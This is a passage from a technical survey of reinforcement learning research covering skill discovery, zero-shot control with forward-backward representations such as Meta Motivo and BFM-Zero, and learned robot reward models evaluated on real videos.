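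Eysenbach and colleagues then defined the cost of adapting from a starting occupancy $\rho$ to a reward $r$. The agent picks a new occupancy $\rho^*$ to minimise

$$\underbrace{\max_{\rho^+}\sum_s \rho^+(s)r(s) - \sum_s \rho^*(s)r(s)}_{\text{regret}} + D(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho)$$

where regret is the reward that the agent still misses, and the second term is a charge for moving away from the start. They proved that the start with the lowest worst-case cost is the average occupancy of the skills that maximise mutual information, and that this cost equals the mutual information. An agent can produce this occupancy by picking one of the skills at random in each episode, using the probabilities found in training.

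An agent can always move all the way to the best occupancy and have no regret, so the smallest possible sum of regret and distance moved is at most the distance to that occupancy. An adversary can choose a reward that raises the sum to this limit for the furthest corner, so the best start is the one whose furthest corner is nearest.

Suppose a gripper can stay at any of three drawers and moves between them in no time, so every point of the triangle is achievable. The best start spends a third of the time at each drawer. Each corner is then at a distance of $\log(1/\tfrac13) = \log 3$, or about 1.10. Any other start gives some drawer less than a third and puts that drawer's corner further away. With shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, for example, the greatest distance is $\log 10$, or about 2.30. The mutual information is also $\log 3$, because the three skills are equally likely and the drawer reveals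 which one is active.

### Why the skills miss some tasks

Skills that maximise the average distance may not form a complete set. Eysenbach and colleagues plot a three-state world in which maximising mutual information finds only two distinct skills, because adding a third would lower that average.

A ball on a ridge between two troughs shows how this can happen. The agent can push the ball left or right, or try to balance it. Balancing works with probability 5/6 at each step. Otherwise the ball rolls into one of the troughs at random and stays there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the polytope has three corners.

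| Policy | Left trough | Ridge | Right trough | Distance from the average of the two pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Push right | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Balance | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.31 |

Using only the two pushes, half the time each, gives a mutual information of 0.62. Using all three policies equally often would lower it to 0.48, so the method leaves balancing out. If someone then rewards time on the ridge, the better push gets a reward of 0.1, while balancing would get 0.4. Yet the average of the two pushes is a reasonable starting point for learning to balance, because it is closer to balancing than to either push.

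The method can miss a huge number of policies. It finds at most $S$ distinct skills unless several corners are exactly equally far from the average, and asking for more only produces duplicates. The polytope can have up to $A^S$ corners, so with 10 states and 4 actions, the method finds at most 10 skills for up to about a million corners. Eysenbach and colleagues showed that training one skill for each state-action pair, to repeat that pair, also misses some optimal policies. Jin and colleagues' temporary rewards resemble this approach, but their agent uses the resulting policies only to collect records and plans a new policy for each task.

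### How far the assumptions hold

The theorem's form of adaptation is much easier than real fine-tuning. It is a single exact natural gradient step that changes the occupancy directly. A real agent can only change its network's weights, and it must explore further to find out how that alters the states it visits. The theorem's step also adapts only partway to the reward. When the whole triangle is achievable, the step multiplies each share by $e^{r(s)}$ and rescales the shares to sum to 1. From equal shares, a reward of 1 for one drawer raises that drawer's share only to 58%.

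The analysis also treats each skill as a separate policy that can produce any achievable occupancy. In practice one network has to represent all the skills, and its limits could leave holes in the polytope or split it in two. So the theorem doesn't conflict with Laskin and colleagues' finding that skill-based methods did worst in their benchmark.

The assumption that an adversary chooses the reward is the easiest to replace. Suppose the three drawers have an 80%, 10% and 10% chance of being the task, and the reward is large. Starting with equal shares always gives a loss of about 1.10. Starting with shares that match the probabilities gives an average loss of 0.64, although the loss rises to 2.30 if one of the unlikely drawers is the task. Someone with a rough idea of the coming tasks should usually prefer the lower average.

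Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, showed how to train for average performance on unknown tasks by assuming a distribution over rewards. In the simplest version, every state gets an independent random reward. VISR, a skill-learning method based on mutual information, optimises almost exactly this average, though its designers had not derived it that way. Independent rewards are unrealistic, since the reward for a drawer open by 53 mm would be unrelated to the reward for one open by 54 mm. Ollivier therefore also covers rewards that vary smoothly, rewards for a few random goals, and mixtures of these.

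### Keeping a good start during fine-tuning

Recent theory studies the training methods people use, mostly for language models, instead of a single ideal step. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied coverage, meaning how often a pretrained model produces good responses. If a sixth of a model's responses are correct, picking the best of 20 responses fails only 2.6% of the time. They proved that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for this kind of selection to work, and that pretraining on text tends to improve coverage, provided the text covers the task. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) similarly argues that policies pretrained on demonstrations should keep some probability on every action the demonstrator might take, so that fine-tuning can try it.

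Good coverage at the start may not last. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which the model initially gives the best response at least a sixth of the time, but the basic algorithm REINFORCE makes that response extremely rare before it recovers. The expected reward rises throughout, so the reward curve doesn't show this drop. The number of training steps needed grows exponentially with $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, even when the algorithm computes every gradient exactly.

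A small example shows how the decline can begin. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1/6, a nearly right answer has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 1/2, and the remaining probability is spread over many wrong answers with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.62. REINFORCE changes each answer's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over this average, which is 0.06 for the best answer and 0.14 for the nearly right one. The wrong answers' scores barely change because each is rare. The nearly right answer's score rises so much more than the best answer's that the best answer becomes less likely, even though its own score rises.

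A KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained model doesn't prevent this collapse. The model can become nearly optimal only if the penalty is weak, and a weak penalty allows the collapse. Eysenbach and colleagues' ideal step avoids it by multiplying each probability by $e^{r}$, however small that probability is, so the probability of the best option never falls.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to repeatedly reset the penalty's reference point to the most recent policy. The penalty can then be strong, because each round needs only a small improvement. In the example with three drawers, taking the ideal step after each reset raises the rewarded drawer's share from a third to 58%, then 79%, and to 99% after five steps. For versions of PPO and GRPO, two algorithms common in language-model training, they proved that resets keep the number of samples and training steps in line with the pretrained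 model's coverage. The proof assumes that the pretrained features stay fixed during fine-tuning, whereas full fine-tuning changes them too.

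## Can a pretrained agent follow a new reward without further training?

A pretrained agent can follow many new rewards immediately, though usually less well than an agent trained for each one. On 45 simulated tasks, one humanoid model earned 61% as much reward as separately trained agents, and a larger version earned 72%. The aim of zero-shot reinforcement learning is for an agent to solve any task in its environment, after an initial phase without rewards, with no further learning or planning (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022, *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*). Such an agent has already learned a large family of policies and uses the reward only to select one of them.

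### Separating the future from the reward

The main methods use the successor measure, which describes where a policy will take the agent:

$$M^\pi(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_{t+1} = s' \mid s, a, \pi)$$

This is the expected discounted number of steps that the agent spends in state $s'$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. Multiplying it by $1-\gamma$ gives the state occupancy from that starting point.

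A robot faces a cabinet whose upper and middle drawers are shut. One pull opens a drawer, which then stays open. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights of the steps in an endless episode add up to 10. If the robot opens the middle drawer and then waits, the measure is 10 for the state "only the middle drawer open". If it opens the upper drawer first and then the middle one, the measure is 1 for "only the upper drawer open" and 9 for "both open".

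The value of an action is the measure times the reward, added up over all states:

$$Q_r^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s' \mid s,a)\, r(s')$$

With a reward of 1 for every step on which the middle drawer is open, the robot's first plan is worth 10 and its second is worth 9. If the reward is for the upper drawer instead, the first plan is worth 0 and the second is worth 10. The robot needs no further training to calculate the new values. However, these calculations only evaluate plans the robot already has, and it could never store a separate measure of the states visited under every possible policy.

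### F, B and the task vector

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, found a compact way to store the measures of a whole family of policies. Their forward-backward method works as follows:

1. Each policy $\pi_z$ in the family has a task vector $z$, a list of $d$ numbers.
2. A network $F$ turns a state, an action and a task vector into $d$ numbers that describe the future. A network $B$ turns a state into $d$ numbers that describe how to reach it. Training makes their product match the successor measure:
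$$M^{\pi_z}(s' \mid s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$
where $\rho(s')$ is the share of the recorded experience spent in $s'$.
3. Putting this product into the formula for $Q$ gives
$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top \sum_{s'} \rho(s')\,B(s')\,r(s')$$
4. The sum is the average of $B(s)\,r(s)$ over recorded states. It doesn't depend on the action or the policy, so the program can compute it as soon as someone supplies a reward. The result, $z_r$, is the task vector for that reward.
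5. Each policy takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. For $z = z_r$, that number is the policy's own value under the new reward. A policy that always takes the best action by its own correct values is optimal.

Suppose $B$ has two numbers, one for each drawer, and the program samples four states.

| Sampled state | $B$ | Reward for an open middle drawer | Reward for exactly one open drawer |
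|---|---|---|---|
| Both shut | (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Only upper open | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Only middle open | (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Both open | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

For the middle drawer, the task vector is

$$z = \tfrac14\bigl[(-1,1) + (1,1)\bigr] = (0,\ 0.5)$$

In this example $F$ is the discounted sum of $B$ over future states. Opening the middle drawer and waiting gives $10 \times (-1,1) = (-10, 10)$. Opening the upper drawer first gives $1 \times (1,-1) + 9 \times (1,1) = (10, 8)$. Multiplying by $z$ gives values of 5 and 4, so the robot opens the middle drawer. The true values are 10 and 9. Both estimates are 5 too low because this small $B$ has no constant term, but an equal error for every action doesn't affect the choice.

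The reward for having exactly one drawer open gives $z = (0, 0)$, and so does the opposite reward, for having both open or both shut. The robot can't tell these tasks apart or prefer any action. A third number in $B$, 1 when the drawers match and −1 when they don't, would fix this. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that, in general, the method treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero.

A person can also give a target state instead of a reward formula. The program then sets $z$ to the value of $B$ at that state, and it can subtract multiples of $B$ at states the agent should avoid.

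### How close the approximation comes

Training needs only recorded moves. The program draws a random $z$, a recorded move from $s$ to $s'$, and another recorded state. It then adjusts $F$ and $B$ so that the predicted visits to the other state from $s$ equal 1 if $s'$ is that state and 0 otherwise, plus $\gamma$ times the predicted visits to it from $s'$.

Touati and Ollivier proved that if the product of $F$ and $B$ is off by at most $\epsilon$ on average, the chosen policy's return falls short of the best by at most $3\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest reward. This bound is informative only if the approximation is very accurate. With $\gamma = 0.98$ and nonnegative rewards, $\epsilon$ must be below 1/3, while the quantity being approximated averages 50.

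*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact solution needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. With fewer, the predicted values for some rewards can be wrong by any amount. The paper also points out that training is circular, because $F$ has to predict the future of a policy defined by $F$, so each keeps changing the other's target. The usual proof of convergence therefore doesn't apply.

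One remedy is to learn the measure of only the policy that collected the data, then choose the best action assuming the agent follows that policy afterwards. Even with perfect training, this does not guarantee an optimal policy. But it scored 24% higher on average across ten simulated domains, so stable training can matter more than a stronger guarantee.

The original approach works well on simple bodies. Touati and colleagues tested several zero-shot methods on tasks from the URLB benchmark, using recordings from other exploration methods. With a good set of recordings, forward-backward agents reached 85% of the score of agents trained on the task rewards.

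### Meta Motivo: a humanoid that learns from human motion

Controlling a humanoid is a much harder test. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained Meta Motivo, a model that controls a simulated human body. The body's state consists of 358 numbers, and 30 times per second the model outputs an action made up of 69 numbers. Even if each of those 69 could take only two values, there would be about $6 \times 10^{20}$ possible actions at every step.

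The researchers give two reasons why purely unsupervised training provides too little guidance here. First, the body is unstable, so exploration without a task is unlikely to produce useful experience, such as walking or getting up. Second, the training loss hardly favours one policy over another. It is based on prediction accuracy across many varied policies, and when $d$ is limited, nothing directs the model's capacity towards movements anyone would want. When the data are also poor, the model tends to collapse to a few policies that do badly on real tasks.

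They therefore steered training with 8,902 recordings of human movement, about 29 hours in total. The recordings contain body positions but no actions, rewards or task labels. Training adds these steps to the forward-backward method:

1. The program averages $B$ over the frames of a recording, which gives the recording a task vector.
2. A discriminator sees a state and a task vector, and learns to tell whether the state came from the matching recording or from the agent's own policy for that vector.
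3. The agent gets a reward of $\log\bigl(D/(1-D)\bigr)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's probability that the state came from the recording. At 0.8 the reward is 1.39, at 0.5 it is zero, and at 0.2 it is −1.39.
4. A critic learns to predict the sum of these rewards, and the policy maximises $F^\top z$ plus a multiple of the critic's estimate.

The researchers tested the agent on 45 handwritten rewards, 50 target poses and 990 recordings held back from training. For comparison, they trained a separate agent for each reward and pose with TD3, a standard algorithm, and one for each recording with a method built for tracking movements.

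| Test | Separate agent per task | Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on reward tasks | 249.7 | 151.7 | 179.9 |
| Target poses reached | 98% | 48% | 66% |
| Held-back recordings tracked | 94% | 83% | 84% |

The comparison slightly favours the separate agents on rewards and poses, because their scores are the best of five runs while the smaller model's are averages. The smaller model took about 12 seconds to score recorded states for a new reward, compute $z$ and run a 300-step episode. A planner with access to the true simulator scored 178.5 on the reward tasks but took at least 30 minutes per episode.

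Fifty people also watched videos of the smaller Meta Motivo model and the TD3 agents. They judged the two about equally successful on the reward tasks, despite the gap in return, and found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases, against 4% for TD3. Some of the reward that Meta Motivo missed may therefore matter little to a viewer. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify how to move, and the model learns that from the recordings.

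Both parts of the training contributed. Without the $F^\top z$ term in the policy's objective, reward and tracking scores fell. A forward-backward agent trained on all 30 million steps from a finished run, without acting itself or getting guidance from human movement, did much worse. The model struggles with movements on the ground, which are unlike most of the recordings. It also can't see its surroundings or handle objects, so it couldn't open a drawer.

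### BFM-Zero: six handmade penalties on a real robot

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to a real Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 controlled joints. They trained in simulation on 40 long motion recordings and varied the robot's mass, friction and sensor noise so the policy would cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. The policy received only what the real robot can sense, while $F$, $B$ and the critics also received the simulator's exact state.

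The researchers still had to write part of the reward by hand. This part consists of six penalties that apply whatever the task vector is, and an additional critic predicts their sum.

| Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|
| Joints at their limits | −10 |
| Rolling of the ankles | −4 |
| Slipping feet | −2 |
| Contact between parts of the body | −1 |
| Orientation of the feet | −0.4 |
| Abrupt changes of action | −0.1 |

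These terms seemed unnecessary in simulation, where scores were very similar without them and some improved. On the real robot, removing them caused severe instability, because the robot used large commands that the simulator doesn't model well and placed its feet less precisely. A general reward learned in a simulator can't penalise faults that the simulator doesn't reproduce, so here the engineers had to write their knowledge of motors and ankles into formulas.

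With one set of weights, the real robot followed rewards for walking speed, turning, wrist height and pelvis height. Because the task vector $z$ is an average of $B$ times the reward, the task vector for the sum of two rewards is the sum of their task vectors. The researchers used this to make the robot walk backwards with its arms raised. These real-world reward tests were demonstrations on selected tasks, without scores.

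In simulation, the deployable model scored 26% lower on reward tasks than an idealised one with full information and no random variation, but only 2% lower on tracking. Part of the gap may come from computing $z$, which was estimated from 400,000 recorded states. Different samples sometimes gave different policies, and a few of the policies for standing still did very badly. Estimating $z$ from the human recordings instead of the robot's own experience gave better policies for ordinary walking but worse ones for crouching and turning on the spot.

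### A good policy that the formula misses

The average of $B$ times the reward also solves a least-squares problem. Among the rewards the model can represent, it gives the one with the smallest squared error over the sampled states. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* why this can select a poor policy. States with low rewards usually far outnumber those with high rewards, so the fit can be good overall but wrong in the high-reward states, which matter most.

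Suppose $B$ is a single number, −1 for a shut drawer and 1 for an open one. Of 100 sampled states, 99 show a shut drawer and have a reward of 0.1 because the gripper is near the handle. One shows an open drawer and has a reward of 1. Then

$$z = \frac{1 \times 1 + 99 \times (-1) \times 0.1}{100} = -0.089$$

The negative sign selects the policy that keeps the drawer shut. Subtracting the average reward first would fix this small example, but not cases where the features can't express the reward.

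Tu and colleagues' method, BLS, starts from the least-squares estimate of $z$ and adjusts it for up to 1.4 seconds. The adjustment widens the gap between the predicted rewards of high-reward and low-reward states, with a penalty for moving far from the original fit. On nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, BLS raised the average success rate of forward-backward agents from 40.8% to 44.8%, and that of agents trained with TD-JEPA, a newer method, from 32.6% to 45.3%. It also improved performance on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks for a model trained with Meta Motivo's method.

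The clearest evidence that the formula is the problem comes from larger task vectors. In one maze, success with least squares fell from 74.3% to 9.2% as the number of features grew from 50 to 500, while success with BLS fell only from 87.7% to 79.6%. Li and colleagues saw something similar in simulation, where their 1,024-dimensional model did worse on rewards than their 512-dimensional one. On selected tasks, however, the larger model matched or outperformed smaller models when they searched directly over $z$, so the network already contained good policies.

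In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) correct $z$ in another way. They use $F$ and $B$ to estimate how often a candidate policy would visit each recorded state, relative to how often that state appears in the data, and weight the recorded rewards by this ratio. They then search for the $z$ with the highest estimated return. They report consistent gains, but in Tu and colleagues' tests the method averaged 40.2%, about the same as least squares, with large gains on some tasks and losses on others.

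No choice of task vector $z$ helps if the family lacks a suitable policy. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (Chandrasekar and Machado, 2026) studies features that represent smooth rewards well but rewards with sharp local changes badly. It trains a second policy on the task reward to choose a new task vector every few steps. This extends what the agent can do by letting it combine several behaviours in sequence, but the method is no longer zero-shot because the second policy needs training on the task.

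### Rewards that nobody can compute in advance

To find $z$, the program needs the reward of many recorded states. These rewards are easy to compute when the reward is a formula and the states come from a simulator log. If a person has to judge each state, labelling 400,000 of them at one per second would take about 111 hours.

*Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) considers rewards that an agent can observe only by acting, such as a user's direct feedback. The agent keeps an estimate of $z$ and updates it after every step. It chooses policies that have a high expected reward under that estimate or lead to features whose rewards are still uncertain. In a 9-by-9 grid, it behaved optimally after about 100 to 150 steps. Labelling all 81 squares would have taken fewer observations, so the experiment shows that the method works but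 not yet that it reduces the number of observations needed. The method also requires features that can express the reward.

### Which tasks should the agent practise?

Training also needs task vectors, which many methods draw evenly from all directions. In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) argue that most such vectors describe tasks on which all policies do about equally well. They prove that, for a random task, the average variance in return between policies is the total variance of the behaviours divided by $d$. If behaviours vary in five directions with a variance of 1 each, this average is 0.1 for $d = 50$ and 0.005 for $d = 1000$. Training noise can hide differences that small.

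Bendib and colleagues instead derive task vectors from the data. They cut recorded movements into pieces, add up the discounted features of each piece, scale the result to length 1 and fit a distribution to the vectors. Sampling training tasks from that distribution improved zero-shot scores by about 20% on average and helped in 13 of 15 comparisons. Mixing uniformly sampled tasks back in generally lowered scores. The gain depends on recordings that resemble the later tasks, and all the tests involved simulated locomotion. In a related approach, Meta Motivo takes some of its training vectors from recordings of human movement.

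### The reward still needs an author

Researchers wrote the 45 rewards for Meta Motivo and the 24 for BFM-Zero by hand, choosing speeds, heights and margins. Zero-shot methods let people do this work when they use the agent instead of before training, so they can test a new version of a reward in seconds rather than training the agent again. But a vague reward doesn't fully determine the behaviour. One of BFM-Zero's arm-raising rewards produced several different movements, depending on which recorded states the program sampled.

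A zero-shot agent does not correct a badly designed reward. One reward in Booth and colleagues' study favoured endless drinking over eating, and a perfect zero-shot agent given that reward would also stay at the water.

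## Can one learned reward model judge many tasks?

One learned reward model can compare finished attempts at many tasks fairly well, but no current model tracks progress reliably from moment to moment. The handwritten drawer reward needs the positions of the hand and the handle, a target position, and constants that turn distances into a score. A general model has to get all of this from camera images and a description of the goal. Researchers have trained such models on ordinary video, on captioned pictures, and on large collections of successful and failed robot attempts.

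### Rewards from unlabelled video

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, replaced the target position with a goal image, such as a photo of the cabinet with its middle drawer open. In their method, VIP, an encoder $\phi$ turns each camera image into a list of numbers. The reward for a step is the amount by which it reduces the distance to the goal image:

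$$R(o_t, o_{t+1}) = \|\phi(o_t) - \phi(g)\| - \|\phi(o_{t+1}) - \phi(g)\|$$

where $o_t$ is the image at step $t$ and $g$ is the goal image. If a pull on the drawer reduces the distance from 10 to 8, the reward is 2, and pushing the drawer back gives −2. This formula amounts to a small penalty for being far from the goal plus a potential-based shaping term, so the shaping doesn't change which policy is best. But the whole reward depends on the encoder placing an image close to the goal image only when the task is nearly done.

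The encoder learns this from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks, which contthe videos contain no robot actions and need no labels. Training treats the last frame of each clip as the goal and assigns a penalty of 1 to every earlier frame, so the value of a frame is minus the discounted number of frames left. VIP uses the negative distance to the last frame as this value. With a discount factor of 0.98, the ideal distances at one, two and three frames before the end are 1, 1.98 and 2.94.

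Ma, Sodhani and colleagues tested the encoder, without further training, on 12 simulated kitchen tasks filmed from three angles. A planner using VIP's reward solved about 30% of the tasks, and about 44% when it searched harder. For eight of the 12 tasks, the reward correlated strongly with an engineer's dense reward from at least one angle. On a real robot, they trained a policy to imitate about 20 demonstrations, using the reward to give more weight to the most useful steps. The weighting raised success at closing a drawer from 50% to 100%, in ten trials each. VIP needs a goal image and a suitable camera angle, but no position measurements.

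Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, trained a model to estimate how much of a task is complete. It receives the initial image, the current image and the goal image. During training, these are frames $i$, $j$ and $g$ of a video of someone doing the task well, and the correct answer is

$$\delta = \frac{|j-i|}{|g-i|}$$

The answer for frame 50 of a clip that runs from frame 20 to frame 80 is 0.5. The model outputs a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reward is $\mu$ minus 0.4 times the distribution's entropy. This penalises uncertainty so heavily that an estimate of 90% complete with a standard deviation of 0.2 gets a lower reward than an estimate of 40% with a standard deviation of 0.05.

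An untrained robot often makes mistakes that videos of skilled people don't show, such as closing its gripper beside the handle. Ayalew and colleagues therefore kept training the model while the policy learned. They continued to use the expert videos, but also trained the model to lower its progress estimates for images from the robot's own attempts to 90% of their current value. This helped most on hard tasks such as opening a door. On an easy reaching task, the robot soon succeeded but its performance later declined, perhaps because the training kept lowering the estimates for behaviour that was by then close to the expert's. *ProgAgent* (2026) uses the same measure of progress but pushes estimates for unfamiliar images towards zero, with high uncertainty.

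Ayalew and colleagues tested PROGRESSOR on a real robot arm, using a version trained only on kitchen videos of people. For each of four tasks, they collected 20 successful and 20 failed demonstrations. In the failed drawer openings, for example, the gripper missed the handle by a few centimetres. On all four tasks, weighting the demonstrations by PROGRESSOR's reward gave higher success rates than weighting them by VIP's or R3M's.

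PROGRESSOR replaces the distance terms in the drawer formula, but it assumes that a task advances steadily from start to finish, so it doesn't suit walking, which repeats the same poses. It also needs videos of successful attempts, and in the simulated tests these came from scripted policies that already solved each task.

### A sentence as the goal

A goal image can be awkward to obtain, because someone may have to complete the task in order to photograph the result. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used a sentence instead. Their method, VLM-RM, relies on CLIP, a pretrained model with one encoder for images and another for text. CLIP learned from captioned pictures to give matching images and captions similar encodings. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two encodings:

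$$R(s) = \frac{\text{text}(l)\cdot\text{image}(s)}{\|\text{text}(l)\|\;\|\text{image}(s)\|}$$

where $l$ is the description and $s$ is the current scene. It is highest when the encodings point in the same direction. The method needs no robot data and no further training of CLIP.

The researchers trained a simulated humanoid to adopt eight poses from prompts such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One of the researchers judged that the best policies for five of the poses, including kneeling and the splits, succeeded in every attempt. The policy for hands on hips succeeded in 64% of attempts, and those for crossed arms and standing on one leg never succeeded. The simulated body has round feet, which may make standing on one leg impossible. The researchers suspect that CLIP could not distinguish the two arm poses well enough from ordinary standing.

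The results depended on the model and on how the simulation was rendered. Of four CLIP models, only the largest gave rewards that trained the humanoid to kneel, although agreement with human labels had improved gradually with model size. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the humanoid knelt successfully in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and adding a better camera position raised it to 100%.

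For the cabinet, VLM-RM would replace the whole formula with a phrase such as "an open middle drawer". It would need a realistic, unobstructed view and a model that can tell the middle drawer from the upper one. Telling the drawers apart could be difficult, since Rocamonde and colleagues list spatial reasoning among CLIP's known weaknesses.

### Learning from failed attempts

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, which give a model little evidence of what failure looks like. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned successes into examples of failure and partial success by keeping a video and changing its instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and failure if it was to clean the pot. The researchers also cut videos off before the task was finished, and added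 recordings of real successes and failures that people had scored.

This gave them 45,072 training examples, each with a video, an instruction and a grade from 1 for no progress to 5 for a finished task. On 2,831 test examples that people had checked, the larger of their two models was off by an average of 0.67 of a grade. That was the smallest error among 22 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

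On a real robot, training with the larger model's grades raised the success rate for opening a drawer from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person judged each attempt. RoboReward replaces the final check on the drawer, but it gives one coarse grade per attempt and has no exact threshold such as 54 mm.

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. Its model, Robometer, estimates progress and the probability of success for each frame. When given two videos, it also predicts which one shows the better attempt.

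In a successful demonstration, the training label for progress rises evenly from 0 to 1. A failed attempt has no obvious label of this kind, because a robot may nearly finish and then drop the object. Robometer can still learn from failures by comparing videos:

- a successful attempt with a failed or less complete one at the same task
- an attempt at the instructed task with an attempt at a different task
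- a normal video with one that runs partly or wholly backwards

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested Robometer on 976 new recordings from three institutions. They measured how well its final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. On this measure, 1 means every pair is in the right order and 0 means no better than chance. Robometer scored 0.64, and the smaller RoboReward model scored 0.50. A version of Robometer trained only on progress labels scored 0.31. Adding comparisons without failed attempts to the training raised this to 0.54, and including failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

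Robometer's progress estimate can replace the distance terms in the drawer formula, and its success estimate can replace the 54 mm check. But Robometer needs a huge training set and a network of about four billion parameters, which must process video to compute each reward. The handwritten formula needs only a few subtractions once the positions are known.

### A test on 1,117 real videos

By November 2026, Liang, Lin and colleagues had listed 114 reward models for robots that build on pretrained models such as CLIP. They sorted the reward models by what each one predicts. RoboReward's grade indicates whether the task is done, while VIP, PROGRESSOR and VLM-RM estimate how far along it is. Other models predict which attempt is better or how much time remains, and Robometer makes several kinds of prediction at once.

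The researchers also built a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, from 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures happened naturally. Annotators marked when the robot met each condition of a task, when a condition it had met no longer held, and whether each camera view showed enough to judge. The researchers then tested 27 evaluators, including specialised reward models and general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

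The strongest evaluators ranked whole attempts well. Using GPT-6.1 Sol's final scores to pick one attempt at each task selected the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. All the attempts in Robometer's top tenth were fully complete, as were 93% of those in RoboReward's top tenth, whereas 47% would be expected in a random selection.

Evaluators differed more on failures that resemble success, such as wiping a table without removing the stain or putting an object in the wrong place. Robometer gave 9% of the benchmark's 34 such failures a final score at least as high as the median for completed attempts at the same task. VLAC-8B, another specialised model, did so for 72%.

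No evaluator reliably detected lost progress. Liang, Lin and colleagues compared the scores with the annotations at one-second intervals. The state of the task changed in 17,381 intervals, of which 1,702 were setbacks. When GPT-6.1 Sol scored whole videos, it detected 24% of the setbacks, and 74% of the setbacks it reported were real. When it compared one moment with the next, it detected 36%, but only 33% of those it reported were real. RoboReward detected 4%, largely because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes.

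General-purpose models responded more to a dropped object than to a misplaced one, probably because a neat placement looks like progress even in the wrong spot. For the same reason, an evaluator might give credit for opening the upper drawer when the instruction was to open the middle one. In one video, a robot putting books back knocked over the shelf. Scores from five of the nine evaluators plotted dropped to nearly zero, but two evaluators ended with higher scores than before the shelf fell.

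None of the evaluators could report that the camera did not show enough. In 22 videos where the camera showed nothing that could reveal progress, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress in 55 to 99% of the intervals when asked to compare consecutive moments. The prompt caused part of this problem because it allowed only two answers, closer to the goal or further from it. Extra cameras helped several specialised models that have a separate input for each view.

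### Why a clock gets a perfect score

A common test of reward models is value-order correlation, which measures how closely a model's scores over a video of a successful attempt follow elapsed time. A model that ignores the images and outputs only the fraction of the video that has passed, $t/T$, would get a correlation of exactly 1, because its scores rise in a straight line with $t$.

This test makes some sense for a successful attempt, because the task usually advances as time passes. But a robot might pull the drawer fully open in three seconds and push it shut in the next three. A score based on elapsed time would be 1 at the end, when the drawer is closed again. A test that uses only successful attempts would not include this case.

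Liang, Lin and colleagues included the clock as a control. The table compares it with some of the evaluators, each using a single camera. The ranking measure is the one Robometer's developers used. The last column combines the share of setbacks detected with the share of reported setbacks that were real, and a perfect score is 1.

| Evaluator | Correlation with time | Ranking of finished attempts | Detection of setbacks |
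|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The clock's score never falls, and it gives every attempt the same final score, so it can't rank them. Robometer's own development tests show the same weakness in using correlation with time as a metric. When the researchers added comparisons and failed attempts to the training, Robometer's ranking score rose from 0.31 to 0.64, but its correlation with time rose only from 0.93 to 0.94.

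Training can also encourage a model to track elapsed time instead of progress on the task. The progress labels for both PROGRESSOR and Robometer come from a frame's position in a successful video. Robometer's reversed videos counteract this to some extent, but a robot dropping a cup doesn't look like a reversed video of a robot picking one up. In the benchmark, Liang, Lin and colleagues also looked at attempts that had setbacks or ended unfinished. Nearly two thirds of the evaluators followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task on most of these attempts.

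### Choosing attempts or guiding every step

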